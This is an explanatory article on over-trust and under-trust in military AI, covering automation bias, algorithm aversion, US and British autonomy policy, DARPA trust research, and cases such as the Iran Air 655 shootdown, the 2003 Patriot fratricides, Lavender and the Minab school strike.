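# Under-trust and over-trust in military AI

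## What it means to trust a military AI system too much or too little

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort sensor data, identify objects, recommend targets and, in some weapons, choose what to fire at. Users have to decide how far to rely on this software, and they can make the mistake of acting on a bad recommendation or rejecting a good one. Officers, researchers and governments disagree about which mistake does more to hold back military use of AI, and they often mean different things by "trust".

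Over-trust means relying on a system more than its accuracy at the task warrants, and under-trust means relying on it less. Both depend on the system's record as well as the person's behaviour, so a soldier who ignores a poor system does not under-trust it, and one who nearly always follows an excellent system may have judged it correctly.

### Misuse, disuse and calibration

The vocabulary predates modern AI and comes from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse of automation as relying on it too much, and disuse as neglecting or underusing it. They used "abuse" to describe designers and managers automating a job without regard for the effects on the people who must supervise it, and argued that abuse can lead to misuse or disuse.

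They traced much disuse to false alarms, which multiply when designers overlook how rare the dangerous event is. Suppose, hypothetically, that one radar contact in 1,000 is hostile, and that an alarm always sounds for the hostile contact and for 2% of the harmless ones. The crew will hear about 21 alarms for each real threat. Anyone who learns to ignore the alarm will be right about 20 times out of 21, but will miss the real threat.

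*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the standard account of trust, defining it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. An operator can trust an aid but lack the time to switch it on, and workload or self-confidence can also make behaviour differ from attitude. The definitions of over-trust and under-trust above concern behaviour, because an investigator can count what people did. Surveys of whether soldiers trust AI measure attitude instead.

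Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's actual reliability in the conditions of use. Lee and See add two refinements, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. When it is poor, the user's trust barely changes even after a large drop in the machine's performance. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function at a particular moment or to the system as a whole. A ship's crew might have good reason to rely on a classifier over open water and little reason to rely on it near a crowded harbour. If they have a single level of trust in the whole system, they will trust it too little over open water or too much near the harbour.

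People who are inclined to trust automation do not necessarily over-trust it. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while the other group caught 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may adjust better to what a machine can and cannot do.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Researchers usually measure over-trust as automation bias, the tendency to accept or wait for a machine's output instead of checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides it into two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The paper's example is a Tesla driver who died in 2016 while watching a film, after the car's software failed to pick out a white trailer against a bright sky. In an error of commission, a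 person acts on wrong advice. The British Post Office did something close to this when it prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters based on faulty accounting software, despite substantial evidence of the faults.

The usual measure of under-trust is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is known to be reliable. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, note that researchers and diplomats pay less attention to it than to automation bias. They suggest this is because current AI tends to fail by producing plausible falsehoods, which makes too much trust the more obvious worry, and because people generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action.

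The same article cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Checking a machine takes the same effort each time, but if the machine errs once in a hundred cases, only one check in a hundred finds an error. People then watch both the machine and the task less closely. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, described the result after trying the company's Autopilot himself: "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits".

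People may also take new risks with equipment they believe to be safe. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, give the example of drivers with anti-lock brakes, who drove faster and closer to the car in front. They concede that later work found the link between safety measures and risk-taking less clear than its first proponent had thought.

A hypothetical example shows how much lower vigilance could matter. Suppose an aid errs in 100 of 1,000 cases and its operator catches 80 of the errors, so 20 get through. A better aid errs in only 20 of 1,000 cases, but the operator, made less vigilant by its good record, catches only 4 of the errors, so 16 get through. The better aid makes 80% fewer errors, but the number that get through falls by only 20%. The team still does better with the more accurate aid, so lower vigilance is not a reason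 to prefer the worse one.

### Four outcomes and what they cost

An operator can err by following an AI aid's advice when it is wrong or by rejecting it when it is right. Trust matters only when the operator and the aid disagree, because otherwise the operator would do the same thing with or without the advice.

In an invented case, an operator and an aid disagree 1,000 times on a yes-or-no question, and the aid is right 900 times. The operator rejects 20% of the right advice and follows 50% of the wrong advice.

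| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Aid is right (900 cases) | 720 correct decisions | 180 errors of under-trust |
| Aid is wrong (100 cases) | 50 errors of over-trust | 50 correct decisions |

This operator makes both errors, but under-trust is far more frequent. Which one does more harm in total also depends on how harmful each mistake is. The totals are equal when one error of over-trust does 180 ÷ 50 = 3.6 times as much harm as one error of under-trust, and above that ratio over-trust does more.

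The same figure settles whether the operator's discretion was worth having. Someone who followed the aid blindly would make 100 errors, all of over-trust. The operator in the table makes 230, having avoided 50 errors of over-trust at the price of 180 errors of under-trust. That is a good bargain only if acting on wrong advice costs more than 3.6 times as much as rejecting right advice. (The two thresholds coincide because this operator follows exactly half of the wrong advice; in general they differ.)

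More generally, let *p* be the share of disagreements in which the aid is right, *r* the share of right advice that the operator rejects, and *f* the share of wrong advice that the operator follows. Over-trust does more total harm than under-trust when each over-trust error is more than *pr* ÷ ((1 − *p*)*f*) times as harmful as each under-trust error. With the same operator and an aid that is right in 60% of disagreements, this threshold falls to 0.6, so over-trust does more harm even if the two kinds of error are equally harmful. With an aid that is right in 99%, the threshold rises to 39.6. But if the operator comes to rely on that better aid, rejecting only 1% of its right advice and following all of its wrong advice, the threshold falls to about 1. The aid's accuracy alone therefore does not determine which kind of error does more harm, because people change how they use a more accurate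 aid.

The harm from over-trust and under-trust, like their rates, varies with the situation. When the aid wrongly recommends a strike, over-trust can kill innocent people, while under-trust only wastes time. But under-trust can also kill innocent people if the aid correctly identifies a civilian aircraft and the crew rejects the identification and shoots it down.

The table also clarifies a claim by Kahn and colleagues (2026) that high automation bias necessitates low algorithm aversion. This is true of a general leaning towards or against machines, but not necessarily of errors, because an operator with poor resolution, who cannot tell good advice from bad, will accept some of each and reject some of each. An Army Research Laboratory report by Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), *A Framework of Automation Use*, starts from the finding that operators often both under-use and over-rely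 on automated aids. Urging these operators to trust the machine more would only exchange one error for the other. They need better grounds for telling good advice from bad.

### Advice and autonomy

All of this assumes that a person receives advice and decides, as happens with a decision-support system, which recommends or ranks options, such as targets, for a person to accept or reject. One example is the American military's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help identify targets. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon system, which the Federation of American Scientists published at the time, covers any weapon that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". Nobody accepts or rejects each target, so the decision to trust the weapon comes earlier, when a commander chooses to activate it in a certain place for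 a certain time.

Semi-autonomous weapons fall between the two. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) explains that they engage only targets that an operator has selected. They include "fire and forget" homing missiles. This category roughly matches what academics call a human in the loop, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026).

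One can consistently want soldiers to rely more on AI advice and less on AI autonomy. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former platoon leader in the US Army Rangers, recalls a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. Ramos authorised fire on what proved to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks software that fused the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but opposes letting a machine make the lethal decision in close ground combat.

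### What American policy requires

The main American text is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not specify how much judgment is appropriate (Department of Defense, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new version kept the old one's ambiguity. Campaigners generally prefer the stricter phrase "meaningful human control".

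The directive does not require a human in the loop. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, June 2026), but the text sets out how the department can approve weapons that select their own targets. It also does not prohibit any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported when the directive appeared. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Some systems are exempt from this review, including operator-supervised defences that protect bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks.

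Most of these duties guard against over-trust. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must keep to the time and area its commander intended, and if it can't, it must stop or get further input. Its interface must show the system's status and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must also establish training and doctrine. The purpose is "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected. This sets a minimum standard for reliability but doesn't require anyone to use a weapon that meets it.

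"Justified confidence", the Pentagon's term for trust based on testing, training and a known record, is closer to calibrated trust. It helps counter both over-trust and under-trust, because a system's record can reveal its weaknesses or give a sceptical operator reason to rely on it if it performs well.

The directive has a large gap because it excludes systems that are not weapons. On a plain reading, this leaves out software that only recommends targets, which is where the table of four outcomes applies most directly. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right.

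The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline of 3 September 2026. The memorandum says earlier administrations slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers, which addresses under-use by institutions more than individual soldiers' aversion to AI. It also requires testing and a curriculum that covers AI's limitations as well as its capabilities. The Council on Foreign Relations' introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* (2026) notes that the memorandum places accountability for the use of AI with the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

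Congress has worried more about over-trust. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the danger of a rapid update that shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The Senate Armed Services Committee had by then finished a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The bill does not specify what that judgment would involve, as NOTUS pointed out.

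### What British policy requires

Australia's coalition partners use three different policy formulations, according to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website. Britain's is "context-appropriate human involvement", from the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The ministry rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without such involvement, but it does not require a person to supervise every engagement in real time. It gives the example of a warship under attack from hypersonic missiles, when the ship's defences may have to fire faster than anyone can react. Requiring human involvement guards against over-trust, while allowing some engagements to proceed without real-time supervision guards against a form of under-trust in which human approval comes too late to be useful.

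A House of Lords committee found this too loose. In December 2023, its report *Proceed with Caution* asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, build human control into every stage of a system's life, and prohibit AI in nuclear command and control. These are precautions against over-trust. In its February 2024 reply, the government declined to adopt a definition and kept to context-appropriate involvement. In November 2024 the ministry issued JSP 936, a directive on "dependable" AI that turns the 2022 principles into duties for the people who develop and use AI. It covers AI across defence, including the decision-support software that the American directive leaves out.

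Both governments have also endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which had nearly 60 signatories by October 2024. Under its training clause, which Kahn and colleagues (2026) quote, states should teach personnel the capabilities and limits of their systems and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Teaching people what a system does well should also reduce under-trust, but the clause mentions only automation bias.

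## The case that too little trust is the bigger obstacle

Most of the rules described above guard against over-trust. Advocates of faster adoption think this is the wrong priority. They argue that rivals are already fielding military AI, that a force that decides more slowly will lose people and perhaps wars, and that a tool is wasted if troops refuse to use it.

The most forceful official statement comes from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the newest commercial models to reach troops within 30 days of public release, and exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Annett and Giordano report in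 *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has also said the department has historically under-deployed AI.

Other advocates of adoption put more weight on earning trust. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created, warned in its 2021 final report that if AI systems routinely failed or behaved unpredictably, leaders would not adopt them and operators would not use them. On that view, developers have to make systems dependable before expecting people to rely on them. Hegseth, by contrast, plans to give operators the tools first, gather feedback within days and then improve the tools.

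The plan also bases funding largely on two measures that officials are to collect: how much people use each system and what it does for the mission. Usage alone is a poor guide to whether trust is warranted, because a unit that follows every recommendation scores higher than one that switches off a failing algorithm. The quality of the funding decisions therefore depends largely on how well officials can measure the effect on the mission.

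### What the 18th Airborne Corps gained from Maven

*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the most striking figure for the benefit at stake. The figure concerns the 18th Airborne Corps, an American army formation that deploys quickly to crises, and its version of the Maven Smart System. The corps developed this version through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which start with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets.

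Maven gives the army's fire-support staff satellite data they could not easily get otherwise. Its computer-vision algorithms highlight possible targets for analysts to review. The software then carries each request through the chain of command to a firing unit, and afterwards helps analysts record the damage. Without Maven, staff do most of this by hand.

Probasco reports that the corps, with about 20 staff, matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war widely seen as the most efficient in American military history. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff.

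If that is right, forces without such software are using a hundred times the labour for the same job. But the study does not give the measure of performance or list what the 2,000 people did, and it compares exercises with a war. Much of the saving seems to come from better access to data and from replacing manual paperwork, neither of which requires trusting an algorithm's judgment. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what an army loses by not having the software than of what it loses when soldiers distrust it.

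Smaller staffs also leave fewer people to check the output. Army leaders hope that units using Maven will make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. This is no longer only a question for exercises, since Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

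Some soldiers in the corps did distrust the AI at first. One said of AI for artillery, "This s--- don't work." Such doubts faded with experience, while developers worked beside the soldiers and revised the software in 90-day cycles. Later, operators sometimes switched algorithms off because they noticed accuracy falling, which Probasco describes as justified scepticism. In another case, soldiers saw an algorithm get worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. These soldiers came to rely on Maven as it improved but kept checking it, which is close to calibrated trust.

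### Explainable AI

The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run two programmes meant to earn users' trust. Explainable AI ran for four years from 2017. Its premise was that people cannot sensibly rely on a machine-learning system if they can't tell why it produced an answer. DARPA's stated aim was for users to trust such systems "appropriately", so the programme was intended to reduce misplaced trust as well as to win over sceptics.

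Some of the research teams altered neural networks to produce an explanation along with each answer, such as a heat map of the parts of an image that most affected the classification, or a sentence describing them. Others used models that a person can read directly, such as decision trees. A third approach was to leave the original system alone, vary its inputs to see how the outputs changed, and fit a simpler model to the results.

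The teams then compared people who saw explanations with people who saw only the system's answers. They asked whether users liked the explanations, could predict what the system would do, performed better at the task and relied on the system when they should. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues reviewed the results in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (2021). Users preferred systems that explained themselves. Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and they were more helpful when the AI was wrong. Complicated explanations could make performance worse by adding to the user's mental load.

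These findings give the adoption-first camp only partial support. A soldier who likes an explanation may become more willing to use the tool, but liking it does not make the soldier better at telling good advice from bad. And if explanations help most when the AI is wrong, their main value may be to prevent over-trust. Many participants also worked online and unsupervised, in conditions very unlike a command post. Later experiments have tested explanations on military officers.

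### Air Combat Evolution

DARPA's other programme, Air Combat Evolution, began in 2019 and used dogfighting to study trust. DARPA imagined a pilot managing a wider battle while AI handled the close manoeuvring, which would work only if the pilot could stop watching the AI. In August 2020, an AI agent built by the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. However, the agent had perfect information about its opponent's position, which a real aircraft would not have.

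To measure trust, researchers at the University of Iowa fitted sensors to an L-29 jet trainer. The pilot being studied sat in the back and worked on a battle-management task while the jet manoeuvred. A safety pilot in front carried out the AI's commands by hand, so from the back seat the AI seemed to be flying. The sensors recorded the back-seat pilot's physical responses and gaze. A pilot who kept glancing up to check on the aircraft presumably trusted the AI less than one who kept working.

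Unlike a questionnaire, measuring how often pilots check the AI captures what they do under physical stress. But it can't show on its own whether a pilot trusts the AI too little, since frequent checking is sensible if the AI is unreliable. To judge that, researchers would have to compare the checking with the AI's error rate in the same manoeuvres.

The programme then moved to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI agents first flew in December 2022. Over 21 test flights, engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A but did not have to take over during the dogfights. DARPA did not disclose who won.

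In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then secretary of the air force, rode in the X-62A for about an hour. He told the Associated Press that not having the technology would be a security risk, and that he was willing to trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons. The flight had not tested that decision, and an hour of good flying is little evidence of how well the AI would make it. Lee and See would call this poor specificity, because confidence in one function had spread to another.

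DARPA has since started a successor programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, on combat between several aircraft beyond visual range. The air force began fitting ordinary F-16s with autonomy software for testing, and prototypes of its uncrewed "collaborative combat aircraft", meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, first flew in 2025. The X-62A flights helped justify this work, but they were closely supervised tests and could not show whether pilots would let the software do the fighting in a war.

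### The shootdown of Iran Air 655

Neither programme provides evidence that anyone died because a crew disbelieved a machine. The usual example is from 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then the most advanced radar and weapons-control system of its kind. The main evidence is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which draws on the ship's data tapes.

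The *Vincennes* was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. Aegis picked it up almost at once, 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". The crew had an airline timetable but did not match the flight to it, partly because the aircraft was 27 minutes late. In *The Fog of War*, Navy historian Cox (2018) also blames the darkness of the room the crew worked in and a time-zone change between Bandar Abbas and Dubai.

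About three minutes into the flight, the identification supervisor saw a military transponder code, Mode II 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor had selected the airliner on the console, but the device that read the codes did not automatically follow the selected aircraft and stayed pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator attached that label to the airliner on the ship's large screens.

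One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand in acknowledgement. The ship sent repeated radio warnings and got no reply. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but waited. In the last minute or so, a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Rogers fired two missiles when it was about 10 miles away, seven minutes after it had taken off.

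| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 13,500 feet at impact | Descending; 7,800 feet in the report after the attack |
| Speed near the end | About 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder code | Mode III 6760, which the airport had assigned | Mode II 1100, as well as a wrong Mode III code |
| Aircraft type | No determination by the system | F-14 |

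Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Captain Rogers might not have fired if the system's data had been his only source. Fogarty attributed the false reports largely to stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which the petty officer, having decided that the aircraft was an F-14, unconsciously distorted the data to fit. General George Crist, the regional commander, criticised the senior air-defence officer for passing on the reports of a descent without glancing at the console in front of him. That officer had testified that he disregarded the data because "I reacted to people".

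Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, arguing that the sensors had never clearly ruled out an F-14 and that Rogers would have had to treat an unidentified aircraft in much the same way. Nobody was disciplined. Crist had issued a letter of censure to the air-defence officer, but the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, had it withdrawn.

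In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn and colleagues present the shootdown as a case of bias against automation, in which a crew taught to be sceptical of its equipment failed to use correct output. This account fits the altitude reports well. But Kahn and colleagues also write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, which goes further than the inquiry did. Crowe noted that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify aircraft types. Aegis recorded a code consistent with an airliner, but Iranian military aircraft could transmit such codes too.

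*Military Robots and the Laws of War* (Singer, 2009) instead treats the case as one of over-trust. It says the computer displayed the airliner with a symbol that made it look like an F-14, and the crew trusted the computer over the hard data. The inquiry contradicts part of this, because people entered the "assumed enemy" and F-14 labels. Still, Crist wrote that entering the F-14 label into the system created an "authoritative identification", so a human guess may have gained credibility by appearing on the screen. The captain of the nearby USS *Sides* also deferred to Aegis. He correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner but, according to Cox, did not tell the *Vincennes* because he assumed that its radar gave a better picture.

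Other writers blame the design. The ship's large screens could not show altitude in real time, so officers had to read it as a number on their own consoles. Crowe recommended showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and Carlucci announced changes to the displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), traces the accident to a development process that gave sailors little say until it was too late to change the basic design.

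Cox's explanation would make the design more directly responsible. He says the airliner's track number changed from 4474 to 4131 during the flight, and the computer gave the old number to an American jet far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, the crew truthfully reported that it was descending at 450 knots. The 1988 inquiry suggested instead that the petty officer had misread the console or confused range with altitude. One detail in its timeline does fit Cox's explanation, though. Shortly before the reports of a descent, an operator briefly selected track 4474 and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots.

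The record supports a narrow claim of under-trust. Aegis had the right altitude, and the people advising Rogers relied on it less than its accuracy warranted. They trusted each other under fire, and the correct figure was hard to see, but there is little sign that they distrusted the machine. The false identification began with over-trust, when the supervisor relied too readily on a transponder reading that belonged to another aircraft. Putting the altitude on the large screen would have done more good than telling this crew to trust Aegis more.

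### Whether distrust is what slows adoption

The main objection to the adoption-first case is that soldiers' distrust may have little to do with slow adoption. Hegseth's memorandum supports this objection. The "blockers" it lists are data sharing, security authorisations, testing and certification, contracting, hiring and other policies, and they do not include troops who reject good advice. Hegseth created a board that can waive any requirement not set by law, and gave officials seven days to justify refusing a request for data.

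Maven's history supports the same conclusion. Probasco lists scepticism about the technology as one challenge among several, along with institutional conservatism, rivalry between intelligence and operations staff, and the financial risk to companies, some of which worked at a loss or before they had a contract. The soldiers' doubts faded as the software improved, but the funding problem lasted longer. In 2024 the corps's version still had no guaranteed long-term money, and the Pentagon decided only in 2026 to make Maven a formal programme, as CSET's *Feinberg's new Maven directive* (2026) noted.

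Slow delivery of software can kill. In 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers after a Patriot air-defence system failed to intercept it. The system had a timing error that grew worse the longer its computer ran without a restart. *Machine Failing* says specialists knew about the error and had written a fix, but did not prioritise it because they doubted that crews would run the system for so long. The deaths happened because developers did not know how crews used the system, and more trust from the crews would not have saved the soldiers.

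Distrust does not always stop adoption. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, tested an early Patriot interface and found it so error-prone that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the interface anyway because it had already spent the money, and soldiers had to use it "whether they like it or not".

Defenders of the adoption-first view can reply that institutions under-trust too. An office that holds back reliable software for years relies on it less than its accuracy warrants, even if every soldier would welcome it. It is fair to extend the term this way, but only for software that someone has shown to be reliable. Hegseth counts testing and certification among the things that slow adoption, and some of those procedures may well be wasteful. But institutions also need tests to find out whether they are being too cautious,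 and test results can give sceptical soldiers a reason to change their minds. Cutting tests to speed up adoption could leave both with less reason to trust the software they receive.

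## The case that too much trust is the bigger danger

People who worry more about over-trust usually cite the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed the three airmen aboard. The Patriot crews might have saved those lives by doubting the machine.

### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait detected a British Tornado jet returning from a mission. The software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The jet did not answer the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. Both men aboard the jet, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, died. The board thought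 the software's criteria for identifying such missiles were too broad, and that the battery crew's training had neglected false alarms.

Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* gives an explanation from John Hawley, the Army psychologist who found the early Patriot interface so error-prone. Much of the software came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles high in the atmosphere. Almost everything on Safeguard's radar would have been hostile, and letting one warhead through could have killed millions of people, so it made sense to bias the software towards shooting. Patriot batteries used software with the same bias at lower altitudes, where there were many friendly aircraft. Neither the crews nor the Army's leaders understood this bias.

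After the Tornado's loss, the Army tried to put people back in control. Crews left the fire-control computer in automatic mode so it would keep tracking threats, but put the launchers on standby. Then a sensor glitch produced a false report of an incoming Scud missile. The battalion's tactical director gave the order "bring your launchers to ready", intending crews to prepare to fire. But the order reconnected the launchers to the computer, which was still in automatic mode, and a missile launched and killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F-18. Two of the Patriots' 11 launches in the campaign brought down allied aircraft.

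Accounts differ on how much the crews decided for themselves. Breaking Defense reports that the battery that hit the Tornado was in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless someone stops it. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was semi-automatic, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified track. The British board described a crew choosing to fire, which fits the second account better and would make the Tornado's loss an error of commission. The F-18 case is harder to classify. Nobody in the battalion meant to fire, so the failure had more to do with misunderstanding the system than with deferring to it.

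In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found a chain of human and technical failures. It criticised the displays, the software and the way the Army ran the system. The Army preferred automatic mode because it was faster, and its 2002 guidance made that mode the default. Critics said the training consisted of "rote drills" and gave crews little practice in judgment. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War, which persisted despite the failure at Dhahran, gave crews another reason not to question the system.

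Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever the crew's formal powers. He also thinks it is a myth that more automation requires less expertise, because operators who rarely step in still need to understand the system well enough to know when they must. Major General Michael Vane described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic". The Army has since increased operator training, but Hawley thinks the increase is not enough.

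### User, design and organisation

Kahn and colleagues use the Patriot to illustrate one of three levels at which automation bias can arise: the user, the technical design and the organisation.

Users make mistakes when they believe a system can do more than it can. American road-safety regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot apparently played a role. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars, but the remedy was a software update that added more alerts, and drivers did not have to read the accompanying summary. Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards that require people to show they understand a system before they use it.

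As an example of design, Kahn and colleagues contrast Airbus, whose software stops pilots from exceeding safe limits, with Boeing, whose software warns pilots but lets them exceed those limits. Both approaches have good safety records when the manufacturer applies them consistently. Boeing departed from its approach when it added stabilising software to the 737 Max without properly telling pilots, and two crashes killed 346 people. Kahn and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to keep to one design philosophy and to tell existing users clearly about any departure from it.

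The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis can both identify a threat and fire at it without human action, but the two services managed them differently. The Navy had several qualified sailors work on identifying each contact, even when Aegis could do it alone, and its training material warned that the identification equipment might malfunction. Kahn and colleagues advise armed forces to review such staffing and training policies regularly as the technology changes.

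The comparison is useful because the two systems are so similar, but a few accidents cannot show that the Navy's approach is safer. The *Vincennes* killed far more people than the Patriots did. A 1991 Navy training manual shows that scepticism about a machine need not make crews slower to shoot. It warned crews that the equipment might be faulty, but told them that if time was short and no correct reply came, they "must assume that the contact is an enemy".

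### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known accusation of over-trust in a recent war appeared in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, which is run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists. Israeli intelligence officers told its reporter Yuval Abraham that the army had used a system called Lavender to rate how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. At one stage, Lavender marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. A related system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to strike.

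The officers said that an internal check of a few hundred names had found Lavender to be right about 90% of the time. They said the army then let staff adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake, and checking the target's sex would have removed only the women among them.

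The army denied this. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

On a rival reading, much of what the officers said is true, but their commanders are to blame. According to the officers, senior staff knew the error rate and approved the system anyway, chose the score above which someone counted as a militant, and allowed strikes on junior militants that they expected to kill as many as 15 or 20 civilians. A commander who knows that one name in ten is wrong and still orders strikes has decided that the errors are acceptable. He has not overestimated the machine, so teaching his staff about automation bias would not change his decision.

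Both readings could be partly right, since a permissive policy and deferential reviewers can exist in the same headquarters. The share of wrong targets that reviewers caught would help distinguish between them, but the army has not published it. The 90% figure also depends on the threshold. Lowering the threshold adds people against whom the evidence is weaker, so a sample taken at one setting is weak evidence of accuracy at another.

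### The school strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. American officials have told reporters that US forces were involved. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026).

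Outdated data is the best-supported cause. The military had listed the site as a target years earlier. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, and American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. These details come from American press reports of September 2026, which the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV relayed in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026).

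Command policy may also have mattered. Three people told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

The evidence that staff deferred to AI is narrower. Investigators reportedly found that some staff at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. If the report is right, these staff made an error of omission, because they took the lack of a warning to mean that the data was sound.

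This partly conflicts with CNN's account, in which the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts, but people ignored them. Ignoring a correct alert is under-trust. The two reports may be about different software, and different people may have made the two mistakes.

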